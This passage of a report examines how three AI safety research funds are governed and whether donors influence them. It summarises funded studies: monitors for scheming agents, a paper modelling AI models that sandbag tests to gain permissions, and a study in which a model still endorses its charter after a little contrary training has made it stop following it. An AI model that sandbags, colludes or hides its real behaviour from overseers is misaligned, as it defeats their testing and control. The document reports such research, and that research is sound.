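- Grantees may not disclose confidential information belonging to DSIT, and the definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the funded work. A grantee's own results should be safe, since the grantee owns them. Results from joint work with AISI's researchers are less clear.
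- DSIT can stop or reclaim a grant if an employee of the grantee brings the department "into disrepute". The agreement does not define this. A paper showing that AISI's tests had missed a dangerous ability would embarrass the institute, and it would be better if the clause exempted honest research.

Both clauses protect the government. They would help a developer only if DSIT used them on its behalf.

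### Control over money and scope

DSIT pays grantees monthly in arrears, which can leave them short of cash. Suppose the team with £450,000 spends it evenly over a year, or £37,500 a month. It has until about the middle of February to claim for January. DSIT then has 30 days to pay after approving the claim, so even if approval is immediate, the money may not arrive until the middle of March. By then the team has spent around £94,000 of its own money. A university can cover that, but a small non-profit may struggle, and AISI offers an advance payment only in exceptional cases.

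Whoever approves the claims therefore has some power over the project. If a developer approved them itself, it could respond to unwelcome early results by disputing whether the team had met a milestone. This risk is lower when the milestone is something like a finished dataset or a draft paper, because it is easier to check that one exists than to judge whether a team has made "progress". AISI accepts papers, code, simulations and prototypes as deliverables, and none of these has to reach a particular conclusion.

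DSIT also has wide powers to alter a project:

- It can change the amount of the grant or the scope of the work by giving reasonable written notice, while the grantee may not change the work at all.
- It reviews each grant monthly, and after a review it can raise or cut the money or set new performance measures.
- It can refuse, at its sole discretion, to let a grantee accept additional money for the project from someone else.
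- It can end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice, as can the grantee.

These terms give a funder more power to steer research than the publication rules do, because it can redirect a project whose direction it dislikes before there is a paper to censor. Here a government department holds that power, so a developer would have to persuade officials to use it on its behalf. Whether a developer could do so depends on how closely AISI works with the companies and how much it needs from them. If a developer held the same powers under its own contract with grantees, it could influence their output directly.

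DSIT had the right to refuse additional money for a project, even if an AI developer offered it to the grantee halfway through.

### Lobbying and equity

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* bars grantees from spending the money on lobbying, which it defines as paying outside firms or staff for activities intended to influence Parliament, the government, or "legislative or regulatory action". For example, a team that concluded from its research that some AI systems were too dangerous to release could not use its grant to campaign for a ban.

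This may benefit developers, because they can pay for their own lobbying and most academics can't. The advantage is limited, because the rule also stops grantees from spending the grant on campaigns against regulation, and professors can still campaign with other money. DSIT's agreement also exempts some activities from its definition of lobbying, including giving evidence to parliamentary committees, answering public consultations on relevant topics and offering evidence-based advice to the government. The team could therefore charge the grant for telling a committee of MPs that its results supported a ban. The cost guidance omits these exemptions, so a researcher who read only the guidance might be more cautious than necessary.

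Equity could give a funder the most control. A grant ends after a year or two, but an investor with shares in a start-up may stay for a decade. Early investors often negotiate for a board seat, regular access to information and a veto over major decisions such as a sale. They can also press the start-up to keep a finding secret for its commercial value, and its managers may agree.

The published rules don't suggest that a developer would hold the shares, but developers might still have influence as customers. A start-up that sells tools for testing or controlling advanced models has only a handful of potential large buyers, and four of them back the fund. Publishing research that embarrassed one of them would be bad for business. Any company selling alignment products would have this problem, though, with or without the Alignment Project.

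### Advisers with ties to developers and grantees

The UK AISI website lists seven expert advisers who "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, while the government's February press release described the project as "led by" them. Three of the advisers, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar, work at American universities, and a fourth, Buck Shlegeris, runs the non-profit Redwood Research. The other three have ties more directly relevant to the fund.

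Zico Kolter, one of the fund's advisers, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. When OpenAI became a donor, the fund therefore had an adviser on the board of one of its funders. AISI and the government both list Kolter's university post but not his OpenAI role.

Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google does not fund the Alignment Project, but it has much the same interest as the donors in which problems outside researchers study. AISI's website lists Levine's position as a visiting one and still has "TBC" beside the name.

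Yoshua Bengio, who advises the fund, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the fund's 60 awards, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals. AISI featured the project first of three in its announcement, where it named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he advises the fund. The government's list of advisers includes Bengio's academic posts but not his role at LawZero.

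It is not public whether any adviser helped select projects. The rules for applicants give the advisers no role, which is some evidence that they had none. But AISI hasn't named the expert reviewers or the members of the selection board, and the seven advisers would be obvious people to ask, since they are specialists who already work with the fund. If Bengio had no part in the decision, the LawZero award is unremarkable, because a fund that excluded every organisation connected to a leading alignment researcher would have few good applicants left. If he did take part, it matters a great deal whether he stepped aside for LawZero's application. In either case, the award provides little evidence about company influence, because LawZero is not a donor and its design departs from the increasingly autonomous agents that the developers sell.

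An adviser who only guides the research focus can still affect every application by persuading AISI to add or drop a topic, while a vote on the selection board affects at most 101. Kolter's and Levine's ties are therefore relevant even if neither ever saw a proposal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published only one sentence on conflicts of interest in selection, telling applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first review onwards "to ensure fair assessment". It didn't define a conflict, or say whether reviewers had to declare shares in a developer, past employment there or a close collaboration with an applicant. Past employment is relevant to AISI's own staff, because the institute advertises that it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DSIT asks more of the researchers it funds, who must have procedures for managing any "actual or perceived bias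 or conflicts of interest".

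## How the AI Safety Fund and the 2026 multi-agent fund are governed

In the Alignment Project, a government institute acts as an intermediary between the developers and the researchers they help fund. The AI Safety Fund never had a government partner, so its donors relied on an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, to keep them separate from the grants. When Meridian closed in 2025, the developers' own association replaced it. The multi-agent fund announced in June 2026 has no outside intermediary. Its backers consider applications jointly, and whichever backer funds a project can add conditions.

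### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

The AI Safety Fund's founders announced over $10 million in total funding in October 2023 without saying how much each donor would give. The corporate donors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the philanthropic donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and the McGovern and Packard foundations. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

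The companies also had a political reason to set up the fund. Earlier that year they had promised the White House to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. Paying only for flattering research would have been a poor way to keep it, so the companies had some reason to want the fund to be independent.

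Most of the money was for measuring dangers, which is narrower than alignment research. The founders wanted new tests of what models can do and new methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. They chose Meridian, a consultancy known for bringing people together and resolving conflicts, to run the fund with help from an advisory committee. The committee was to include outside experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. The industry therefore had a voice from the beginning, though the founders did not say how much power the committee would have.

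Meridian made the first grants by invitation. It announced in April 2024, in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, that the money would go to "solicited grantees". Twelve recipients shared $4 million, over two-fifths of everything the fund has awarded so far. Inviting grantees is a quick way to start a fund, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses them.

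Meridian also limited the fund to research on models that companies had already deployed. This made the work practical, because researchers could use the same models as everyone else, but it meant the research could not help anyone decide whether a company should release a model.

Open competition came in late 2024, with calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, where RFP stands for request for proposals, contained these safeguards:

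- The fund declared itself independent of its funders and said that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal.
- Applicants had to be eligible under a conflict-of-interest policy.
- Applicants had to confirm in advance that they could sign the fund's model grant agreement.
- Evaluators would favour open-source release of results, and applicants had to justify any limits on access by pointing to a risk of harm or a loss of privacy.
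- Each proposal needed a plan for getting feedback from other researchers.

The AI Safety Fund repeated all of these in its cybersecurity call, and the AI Safety Fund did so again for AI agents.

The promise about critics, the most direct of the safeguards, protects a researcher who has publicly criticized OpenAI and now wants money to test its models. But rejected applicants would struggle to tell whether the fund had kept the promise. The fund rejected about nine in ten proposals in this round, so a reviewer who disliked a critic could easily have found another reason to reject the proposal. The promise had value mainly because Meridian, which didn't sell AI, was responsible for keeping it.

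In the calls, the conflict-of-interest policy appears only as a condition on applicants, so it is unclear whether it also covered reviewers or the committee members from AI companies. The calls also omit the terms of the grant agreement, so they do not show whether the fund had a right to see papers before publication. The preference for open release is better evidence about donors' influence on research outputs. It would have lowered the scores of researchers who planned to keep results private, which would not help a donor who wanted to suppress unfavorable findings.

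None of these rules prevented developers from influencing the fund's agenda. Two of the calls were on biosecurity and cybersecurity, which are also main areas of work for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. While Meridian was still in charge, the Forum described the fund's mission as "aligned with" its own mandate. The biosecurity call's suggested reading included papers by Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as papers from the think tanks RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These are weak signs of influence, because anyone worried about dangerous AI in 2024 would probably have put biological and cyber attacks near the top of the list. Still, Meridian's independence protected the choice of grantees better than the choice of subjects.

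### The developers' association takes over

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it was closing, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for American non-profits. It planned to lay off most of its staff, close by the end of September and move some of its projects to other organisations. It mentioned no dispute with the fund's donors, so there is no sign that the companies pushed it out.

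The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its member companies fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, though it says that it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The philanthropies that gave to the fund have no seat on the board. At least four of the six members work in policy or public affairs.

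In a transition notice on its website, the AI Safety Fund justified the change by saying that the Forum brought a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and an ability to "align research investments with emerging AI safety priorities". Under Meridian, the fund had presented its distance from the developers as an advantage. The same page still described the fund as "independently administered by Meridian".

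The table compares the published safeguards before and after the change. The entries for the later period come from the Forum's December 2025 grant announcement, its annual report and its current page about the fund.

| Safeguard | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator separate from the donors | Yes | No, the four company donors help oversee it |
| Promise not to exclude critics of the donors | In all three calls | Not mentioned |
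| Conflict-of-interest policy | Applied to applicants | Not mentioned |
| Advisory committee | Included outsiders and company experts | Not mentioned |
| Open competition | Three calls in late 2024 | No new call announced |
| Support for "independent research" | Stated | Still stated |

The Forum may have kept some of the safeguards it no longer mentions. Researchers had applied in January 2025 under the promise about critics, and judging them by a different rule would have broken that promise. The Forum has clearly dropped the statement that the fund is independent of its funders. Grantees can still do independent research in the sense that nobody tells them what to find, but an association that four of the funders help run now controls the money.

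The Forum had reasonable grounds for taking over the fund. More than half of the money was still unspent, over 100 teams were waiting for an answer, and the administrator was running out of cash. The Forum already knew the fund and could take it over quickly. It also knows which tests developers would use, which matters because unused tests do little for safety. But the donors could have got most of these benefits by hiring another non-profit and asking the Forum for advice. They have not said whether they looked for one, or whether the philanthropies agreed to the choice.

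The AI Safety Fund was vulnerable even before Meridian got into trouble, because its independence came from its arrangement with that one organisation and its founders had published no rule about who should replace Meridian. Once Meridian left, the donors had the strongest claim to decide what happened next.

### Who chose the 2025 grantees

In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals. The annual report puts their total at more than $5.2 million, an average of about $470,000 each. The grantees include four universities (Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto), non-profits and companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* attributes the selection to "a rigorous review process" but names no reviewers.

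The dates narrow down who made the choice:

- 20 and 31 January 2025: deadlines for proposals
- 12 May: Meridian announces its closure
- 13 June: the Forum publishes an email address of its own for questions about the fund
- end of September: Meridian plans to have closed
- November: the Forum awards the grants, according to its annual report
- 11 December: the Forum announces the grantees

Meridian had more than three months between the last deadline and its closure announcement. AISI had planned to process over 800 applications to the Alignment Project in about ten weeks, so Meridian had time to rank 100 proposals. The transition notice is also consistent with Meridian having done so, because it said the Forum would share "funding outcomes from the recent grant cycle", which could mean decisions Meridian had already made.

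But if Meridian had settled the list by May, it is odd that the grants took another six months. Moving the money and redrafting the contracts may explain some of the delay. The Forum may also have reviewed the proposals, either again or for the first time. Either way, the Forum made the 2025 awards, and nothing published suggests that it had to follow a ranking it had inherited. Meridian may have helped to pick the grantees, and a dated copy of the reviewers' scores would settle whether it did.

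The funded projects do not look as if they were chosen to protect the companies. Apollo Research is building monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, meaning the hidden pursuit of goals their users didn't give them. The University of Illinois is testing what agents that can operate a computer could do in a cyber attack. Good results from either project could embarrass a Forum member. But a careful developer would also want this work done, and without the rejected proposals it is impossible to know whether the Forum turned down anything more threatening.

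Two of the 11 grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had received money from the fund before. SecureBio used its earlier grant for a 322-question test on practical problems in virology laboratories, which it made available to regulators and academics as well as companies. Funding a team again after good work is sensible, but it also gives grantees a reason to stay on good terms with the administrator. This incentive matters more now that the administrator answers to the companies whose models the grantees test.

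Nemesys's earlier project produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that the project was complete but that the prompts and related papers were awaiting a review of whether they were safe to release. According to the Forum's annual report six months later, they were still awaiting it. Such material calls for care, but the Forum hasn't said who conducts the review. If its own members do, they can delay research on their own products, and it can be hard to tell whether a delay reflects caution or an attempt to control the research.

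The Forum used a better arrangement for a study it funded with the philanthropy Sentinel Bio, in which novices attempted a laboratory procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts decides when the results can be released. The AI Safety Fund could use a similar board for its own grants.

The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum describes the fund as "$10 million+" on its website and as $12 million in its annual report, so between about $1 million and $3 million may be left, minus running costs. The Forum plans to spend this on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Its web page used to invite researchers to register their interest in future rounds, but the Forum has removed that invitation. If the Forum picks the last projects itself, the fund will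 return to making grants by invitation, as it did at first, but the Forum, which is the companies' association, will now choose whom to invite.

### How the multi-agent fund awards money

The multi-agent fund offers up to $10 million in total for projects lasting one or two years. Applicants could ask for either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation asked for proposals by 8 August 2026 and promised decisions in the autumn. The partners do not appear to have published any awards by early December.

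They invited research in four areas:

- **Test environments:** realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can study many agents over long periods
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents fail, and how they come to do things that none of them could do alone
- **Agent infrastructure:** systems that let agents prove who they are, build a reputation and make binding commitments
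- **Oversight and control:** ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to its source and intervene

One of the partners' eight published criteria, "philanthropic fit", is meant to keep philanthropic money from paying for companies' ordinary product research. Applicants have to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. For-profit companies cannot lead a project, but they can join one led by a university or non-profit. The rules do not exclude the companies behind the fund.

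The partners told applicants that "the parties jointly supporting this funding call" would consider the proposals, which, read plainly, includes Google DeepMind. They named no reviewers or selection board and published no conflict-of-interest rule with the call. They also did not say how they would settle a disagreement over a proposal between, for example, Google DeepMind and ARIA. Each partner can attach its own conditions to the projects it pays for, so each probably makes the final decision about its own money.

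Two of the five partners listed on the call, Google DeepMind and Google.org, belong to the same company. The partners gave no breakdown of the $10 million, so nobody outside the partnership knows how much of it is Google's. If Google chose the projects it funded, an $8 million share would let it pick most of the grantees, while a $1 million share would cover one large project or three small ones.

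Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, manages the call and is also a donor to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. It usually pays for projects with a series of one-year gifts to the lead researcher's institution. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), from an earlier programme, explains that a gift needs only a simple letter, while a grant comes with a signed contract covering matters such as intellectual property. Schmidt Sciences does not normally seek ownership of what researchers invent.

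ARIA's standard grant agreement is much stricter. Researchers may not change their project without written permission, and they may not unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA asks for. The partners have not said whether ARIA will use this agreement for the multi-agent projects. If it does, two teams that answered the same call could have very different amounts of freedom.

Suppose a team wins $600,000 for two years. With a gift from Schmidt Sciences, it might receive $300,000 and a short letter, and would own anything it invented. It would then have to report on its progress, which Schmidt Sciences would consider "among other factors" in deciding whether to pay the other $300,000. With a standard ARIA grant, the team would have a contract for its project but would have to negotiate any change of direction. The gift gives the funder fewer legal means of controlling a paper, but a team still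 waiting for half its budget may want to avoid displeasing the funder. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance where a university or local law requires it, which would reduce this pressure.

The partners set no common rule on publication. They welcome open tools but neither guarantee a right to publish nor reserve a right to review papers first. A team that Google pays would need to check its own award documents for either clause. The partners ban lobbying and exclude research that advocates a specific policy from the call.

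### Whose questions the multi-agent call asks

Google DeepMind's influence on the agenda is easier to trace here than a developer's influence on the other two funds, because the organisers name the work that inspired them. Google DeepMind's paper *Distributional AGI Safety* considers whether very powerful AI might arrive as a network of weaker agents with different tools and data. The call includes related questions about "collective agents", groups that pursue goals or have abilities that no single member has. ARIA argues in its programme document for technology that lets agents make secure contracts without a middleman, and the call has a matching topic on commitments. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its report of collusion and conflict between agents, and the call includes work on detecting collusion.

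Critics of company funding would object that a donor should not help set the research questions. A donor can direct researchers toward problems it needs solved and away from questions it would prefer nobody asked. Steering them away from questions is more worrying because it leaves little evidence. Schmidt Sciences and its partners did at least publish a list of excluded topics, which readers can check for signs of such steering.

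The call excludes work on "agentic inequality and power concentration", meaning technical ways to reduce the gap between those who can deploy powerful agents and those who can't. Google is among the companies with the most to lose from such work. The organisers say it is a separate agenda, and the call does focus on accidents and attacks in networks of agents rather than on who owns them. The call also excludes the safety of individual agents, help for human negotiation and purely philosophical work, none of which threatens Google in particular. A narrow call has to leave out a great deal, so this exclusion alone proves little about Google's influence.

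The section on infrastructure gives A2A, a protocol that Google released in 2025 to let agents communicate, as an example of the systems now emerging. The organisers tell applicants to test and strengthen existing infrastructure, because replacing "increasingly entrenched incumbents" would be "less tractable". This advice suits Google, whose protocol might become an incumbent. It also differs in emphasis from ARIA's own document, which favours new infrastructure as a way to preserve pluralism.

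There are also innocent explanations for this. Replacing a widely used protocol is hard, and a two-year grant of $300,000 is unlikely to be enough. ARIA may be funding new infrastructure through its own programme, and the organisers say they left out some topics because other channels already cover them. They also write that current protocols tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security, and ask researchers to find the faults. A team could therefore publish serious flaws in A2A, even though Google would not welcome it.

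Some of the fund's money may also return to developers, since a team could spend part of its grant on access to models from Google or its rivals. The organisers reject "toy systems" and want experiments with agents built on the most advanced models, which only a few companies sell. This requirement makes scientific sense because simple simulated agents may behave very differently from real ones. The organisers also accept smaller models if researchers can show that they are faithful stand-ins for the advanced ones.

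The main reply to the objection is that donors know which problems are neglected. A company that deploys agents sees them fail before academics do, and it knows which problems its own safety teams have no time for. The claim of neglect is more believable here because no single company is responsible for failures between agents from different companies. If an OpenAI agent and a Google agent collude to raise prices, each company can regard the problem as partly the other's, and neither would get the full benefit of solving it.

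This is a good argument for listening to Google about what to include, but a much weaker one for letting it help decide what to leave out. A company has little reason to hide a neglected problem if it would gain from a solution, but good reason to stay quiet about one whose solution would reduce its sales or invite regulation. Problems of the second kind are the most likely to depend entirely on outside funding.

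Google probably did not determine the subject. The organisers trace the ideas back to work from the 1980s. There is also slight evidence that the call does not simply copy Google's priorities. When Google DeepMind announced the fund, it promoted its recent research on "AI Agent Traps", about the dangers agents face in hostile environments, but the call excludes a closely related topic, the defence of individual agents against malicious web content.

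Google's effect on the details of the call is harder to rule out. A draft from before Google joined, if one exists, would show whether the call already advised against replacing existing infrastructure. The next best evidence would be later calls that ARIA or the Cooperative AI Foundation issues alone. If those invite work on replacing incumbents' protocols or on concentration of power, the case that Google influenced the agenda will be stronger.

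### The three funds compared

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | AISI, with seven outside advisers | Meridian, within a mission the donors agreed; since 2025, the Frontier Model Forum | The partners, including Google DeepMind |
| Who selects | AISI's staff, then a panel and a board; individual funders may also score applications | Invitation in 2024; the Forum made the 2025 awards, possibly using Meridian's reviews | The partners jointly, by a procedure they have not published |
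| Who administers | AISI, though partners may issue their own contracts | Meridian until 2025, now the Forum | Schmidt Sciences, though the partner that pays sets the final terms |
| What the fund discloses | Criteria, winners, DSIT's standard contract and some donors' contributions | Criteria, the 2025 winners and the total for each round | Criteria, excluded topics and the size of awards |
| What it does not disclose | Reviewers and who paid for each project | Reviewers, each donor's contribution and the size of each 2025 grant | Reviewers, each partner's contribution and any common publication terms |
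| What happens if the administrator leaves | No published plan; DSIT's contracts would remain with the department | No published plan; in 2025 the company donors' association took over | No published plan; the other partners could still pay for their own projects |

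## What the awards and the institute's dealings with its donors show

AISI's rules gave donors some room to influence the awards. Any such influence might show in the questions AISI asked, the projects it funded or how it has treated the donors' models since. The questions and projects match the interests of AISI's staff more closely than those of any company. AISI's dealings with the donors are harder to judge, because AISI needs developers' cooperation to test their newest models whether or not they gave to the fund.

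### The research agenda

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* groups its questions by academic discipline so that newcomers to alignment can find problems they know how to work on. Its parts include information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, and economics and game theory. The UK AI Security Institute ordered the parts from most theoretical to most empirical. Towards the empirical end, the Alignment Project invited researchers to design benchmarks, including some for behaviour that people cannot efficiently oversee. Every part serves the fund's two aims of restraining AI systems that attempt dangerous actions and designing systems that do not attempt them.

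AISI asked economists how well a safety mechanism would hold up if an AI could take actions its designers had not anticipated. It suggested borrowing from robust mechanism design, which looks for rules that work even when the person setting them knows little about the participants, and cited a 2005 paper by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Bergemann and Morris then won one of the 60 awards.

Hilton (2025) posted the agenda on 1 August, two days after the Alignment Project's launch (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The agenda therefore appeared more than six months before OpenAI and Microsoft gave their support, but not before Anthropic and AWS gave theirs. Anthropic and AWS could have seen a draft. The opening post has eight authors, including Irving, Hilton, Jacob Pfau and David Africa, and appeared under AISI's name.

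Hilton wrote that the team had deliberately focused on areas that people working on AI safety underrate. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* gives some context, describing safety work inside AI companies as confined to a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through "a dose of groupthink". A donor that wanted cheap help with its own research programme would probably have asked for work closer to it.

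AISI suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Only Anthropic was a donor, and the examples include none of OpenAI's research. AISI seems to have chosen well-known lists regardless of who was providing the money. Still, a researcher could propose a problem straight from a developer's list and be in scope.

Another reason the emphasis on theory could suit the donors is that a theorem about a hypothetical agent is less likely to embarrass an AI developer than an experiment on its commercial model. But UK AISI's team and advisers had their own reasons for liking theory. On the project's website, UK AISI quotes two of the advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praising the search for provable guarantees.

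Irving and Pfau, who co-wrote the agenda, later helped to found Resolution, a non-profit whose only initial funder is Coefficient Giving. Resolution lists complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and mechanism design among its interests. They therefore chose much the same subjects as in the agenda without money from a developer, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic or AWS had talked them into those subjects in 2025.

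The comparison is less informative about what the agenda leaves out. AISI asked for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI systems, which excludes most research on the companies themselves, such as whether they keep their safety promises or how they lobby. This boundary is normal for an alignment fund, and AISI might well have drawn it without any company's help. But it means the donors could back the fund with little risk of paying for an investigation of their own conduct.

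### Who won the awards

The 60 projects, in eight countries, cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The table below lists ten that AISI, the winners' employers or the researchers themselves have described. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department (MS&E), describes two of the university's three projects. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports the award in Toulouse, and Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports two of the four projects that CIFAR pays for.

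| Project | Recipient | Country | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero (non-profit) | Canada | Building a new kind of system |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale, MIT and colleagues | US | Economic theory |
| Predictable training | Stanford | US | Physics and experiments |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | US | Mathematical theory |
| What data agents need to reflect people's preferences | Stanford | US | Statistics |
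| Whether models know when someone is testing them | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Experiments |
| Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Toulouse School of Economics and Northwestern | France and US | Economic theory |
| Trustworthy and secure AI (two projects) | Amii | Canada | Not stated |
| Stress tests of a training method | Arcadia Impact (non-profit) | UK | Experiments |

These ten are not a random sample, and the table probably overstates the share of large universities, which publicise their grants more than small teams do. The table does show that AISI funded a good deal of theory, as its agenda implied, and attracted established researchers from other fields, including the prominent economists Bergemann and Morris and the physicist Eva Silverstein.

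### What three of the projects are trying to do

Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the economics of writing rules for people who have their own aims and private information. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay, but can choose rules that lead bidders to reveal it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this approach to AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They assume that the designer doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can do. The agent can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

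Suppose a company tests a model before deciding how much freedom to give it. The right action depends on circumstances, which the paper represents as a number θ. If the model takes action a, the company loses (a − θ)². Without restrictions, a model with bias b takes action θ + b, so the company loses 4 if the bias is 2 and 9 if it is 3. The company wants to restrict only the biased models, but it can't observe bias directly.

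If the less capable models are the more biased ones, the company can solve the problem by giving broad permissions to any model that passes a test too hard for the biased models. If the more capable models are more biased, the company would want to give fewer permissions to the models that pass. A capable model would then fail on purpose to get the broader permissions meant for weaker ones. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing then gains the company nothing, and that its best option is to set one list of permitted actions for every model.

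This matters to the donors because the paper cites Anthropic, along with Google DeepMind, as a company that ties deployment to test results. It also matters to AISI, much of whose work is testing models. A more encouraging result for developers is that a company can in theory get a stronger AI to do exactly what people want by carefully choosing which rewards a weak AI monitor may offer, even if the monitor has a bias the company doesn't know about. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately oversimplified and the paper as preliminary.

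Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford aims to explain how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. That requires a definition of catastrophe, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to supply one in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They acknowledge funding from AISI but do not name the Alignment Project. They point out that theorists often measure an AI's performance against the best possible result, which makes a mildly disappointing assistant and a disastrous one both merely suboptimal. Others measure against the worst possible result, but that describes a malicious AI, and the usual fear is of one that pursues some other goal and does terrible damage as a by-product.

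Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points:

- **Baseline value** is what people can expect, judged by their own preferences, if nobody deploys the AI at all.
- **Orthogonal value** is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution over histories, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe, with the history independent of what people want. This might amount to rearranging the world at random at every step.

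An AI does harm if it leaves people below the baseline, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer the result comes to orthogonal value. On a scale where the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal outcome is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might lower the score to 99.99. An AI that undid most of what people have built, or used up the oxygen they breathe, might lower it to 5.

Theorists could use the definition to prove whether a given way of training an AI risks catastrophe or only disappointing results, though it doesn't show that any real system is dangerous. It also compares deploying a system with not deploying it, which a regulator would need to do when deciding whether to block a release.

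Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, study training, in which a rule called an optimiser adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. The process is like a ball rolling downhill into one of many valleys of low error. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which valley the ball will reach, so two models that do equally well in training might behave differently afterwards. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. Roughly speaking, the ball keeps its energy instead of losing it to friction, and its chance of being in any given region follows a known probability distribution.

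According to the UK AI Security Institute, the project will test at a meaningful scale whether this method can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. It will also test whether a change to the attention blocks in transformers, the design behind most large language models, makes training faster and improves performance. Developers would benefit from these improvements even if the method did nothing for safety.

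Part of this work was under way before the award. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, a paper Silverstein co-wrote that appeared in January 2026, credits grants from the Simons family's philanthropy. It also describes Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as instrumental in the research and thanks the company for a trial subscription. The subscription was worth very little, but it shows how hard it would be for AISI to find researchers who have received nothing from a developer.

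### A result that a donor might not have wanted

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), produced with money from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, is the published study that comes closest to criticising the donors' methods. It tests a technique that Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied, in which a developer trains a model on many documents about how an AI should behave before teaching it to act as an assistant. The developer hopes the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations that nobody demonstrated.

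Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit. They first trained the model on about 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents describing dispatchers that follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples of the task in which the same choice always satisfied the charter and maximised profit. When they tested the model on cases where the charter and profit conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

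Next they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

The technique also worked poorly for rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. For two such rules, midtraining raised the largest model's compliance rate from 19% to 53% and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues concluded that the public evidence is too limited to be confident that midtraining can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. The setting is artificial and the models are well short of the best available, so these results cast doubt on the technique but don't refute it.

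The grantees reached a discouraging conclusion about a method that two donors had studied, and they published it within seven months of the awards. This is good evidence that, in at least one case, donors did not influence what grantees published. The evidence is only moderately strong, because safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably want to know if the method was brittle.

Baines and colleagues also warned that their version of midtraining, which they based on public information, might not match what the leading companies do, and they asked the companies to be more open. The Alignment Project could offer researchers computing credits that the donors sell, but this team still had to work out the donors' training methods from published papers. The companies might have helped the team more by sharing their knowledge than by giving money.

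### Looking for donors' influence in the awards

None of the published papers lists a donor among its researchers' affiliations. Andrew Koh, who wrote the mechanism design paper with Bergemann and Morris, lists positions at Columbia and Google DeepMind, but Google doesn't finance the Alignment Project. Baines and colleagues list only Arcadia Impact and Resolution.

AISI's name recurs in these records. David Africa, who helped write the research agenda, co-authored the midtraining study and now works at Resolution. Silverstein thanks Africa for comments in the January paper, and Bergemann and colleagues thank Pfau. This is not improper, since AISI offered its researchers' help to shortlisted applicants and grantees. But the records suggest that if anyone's taste shaped the portfolio, it was the AISI alignment team's.

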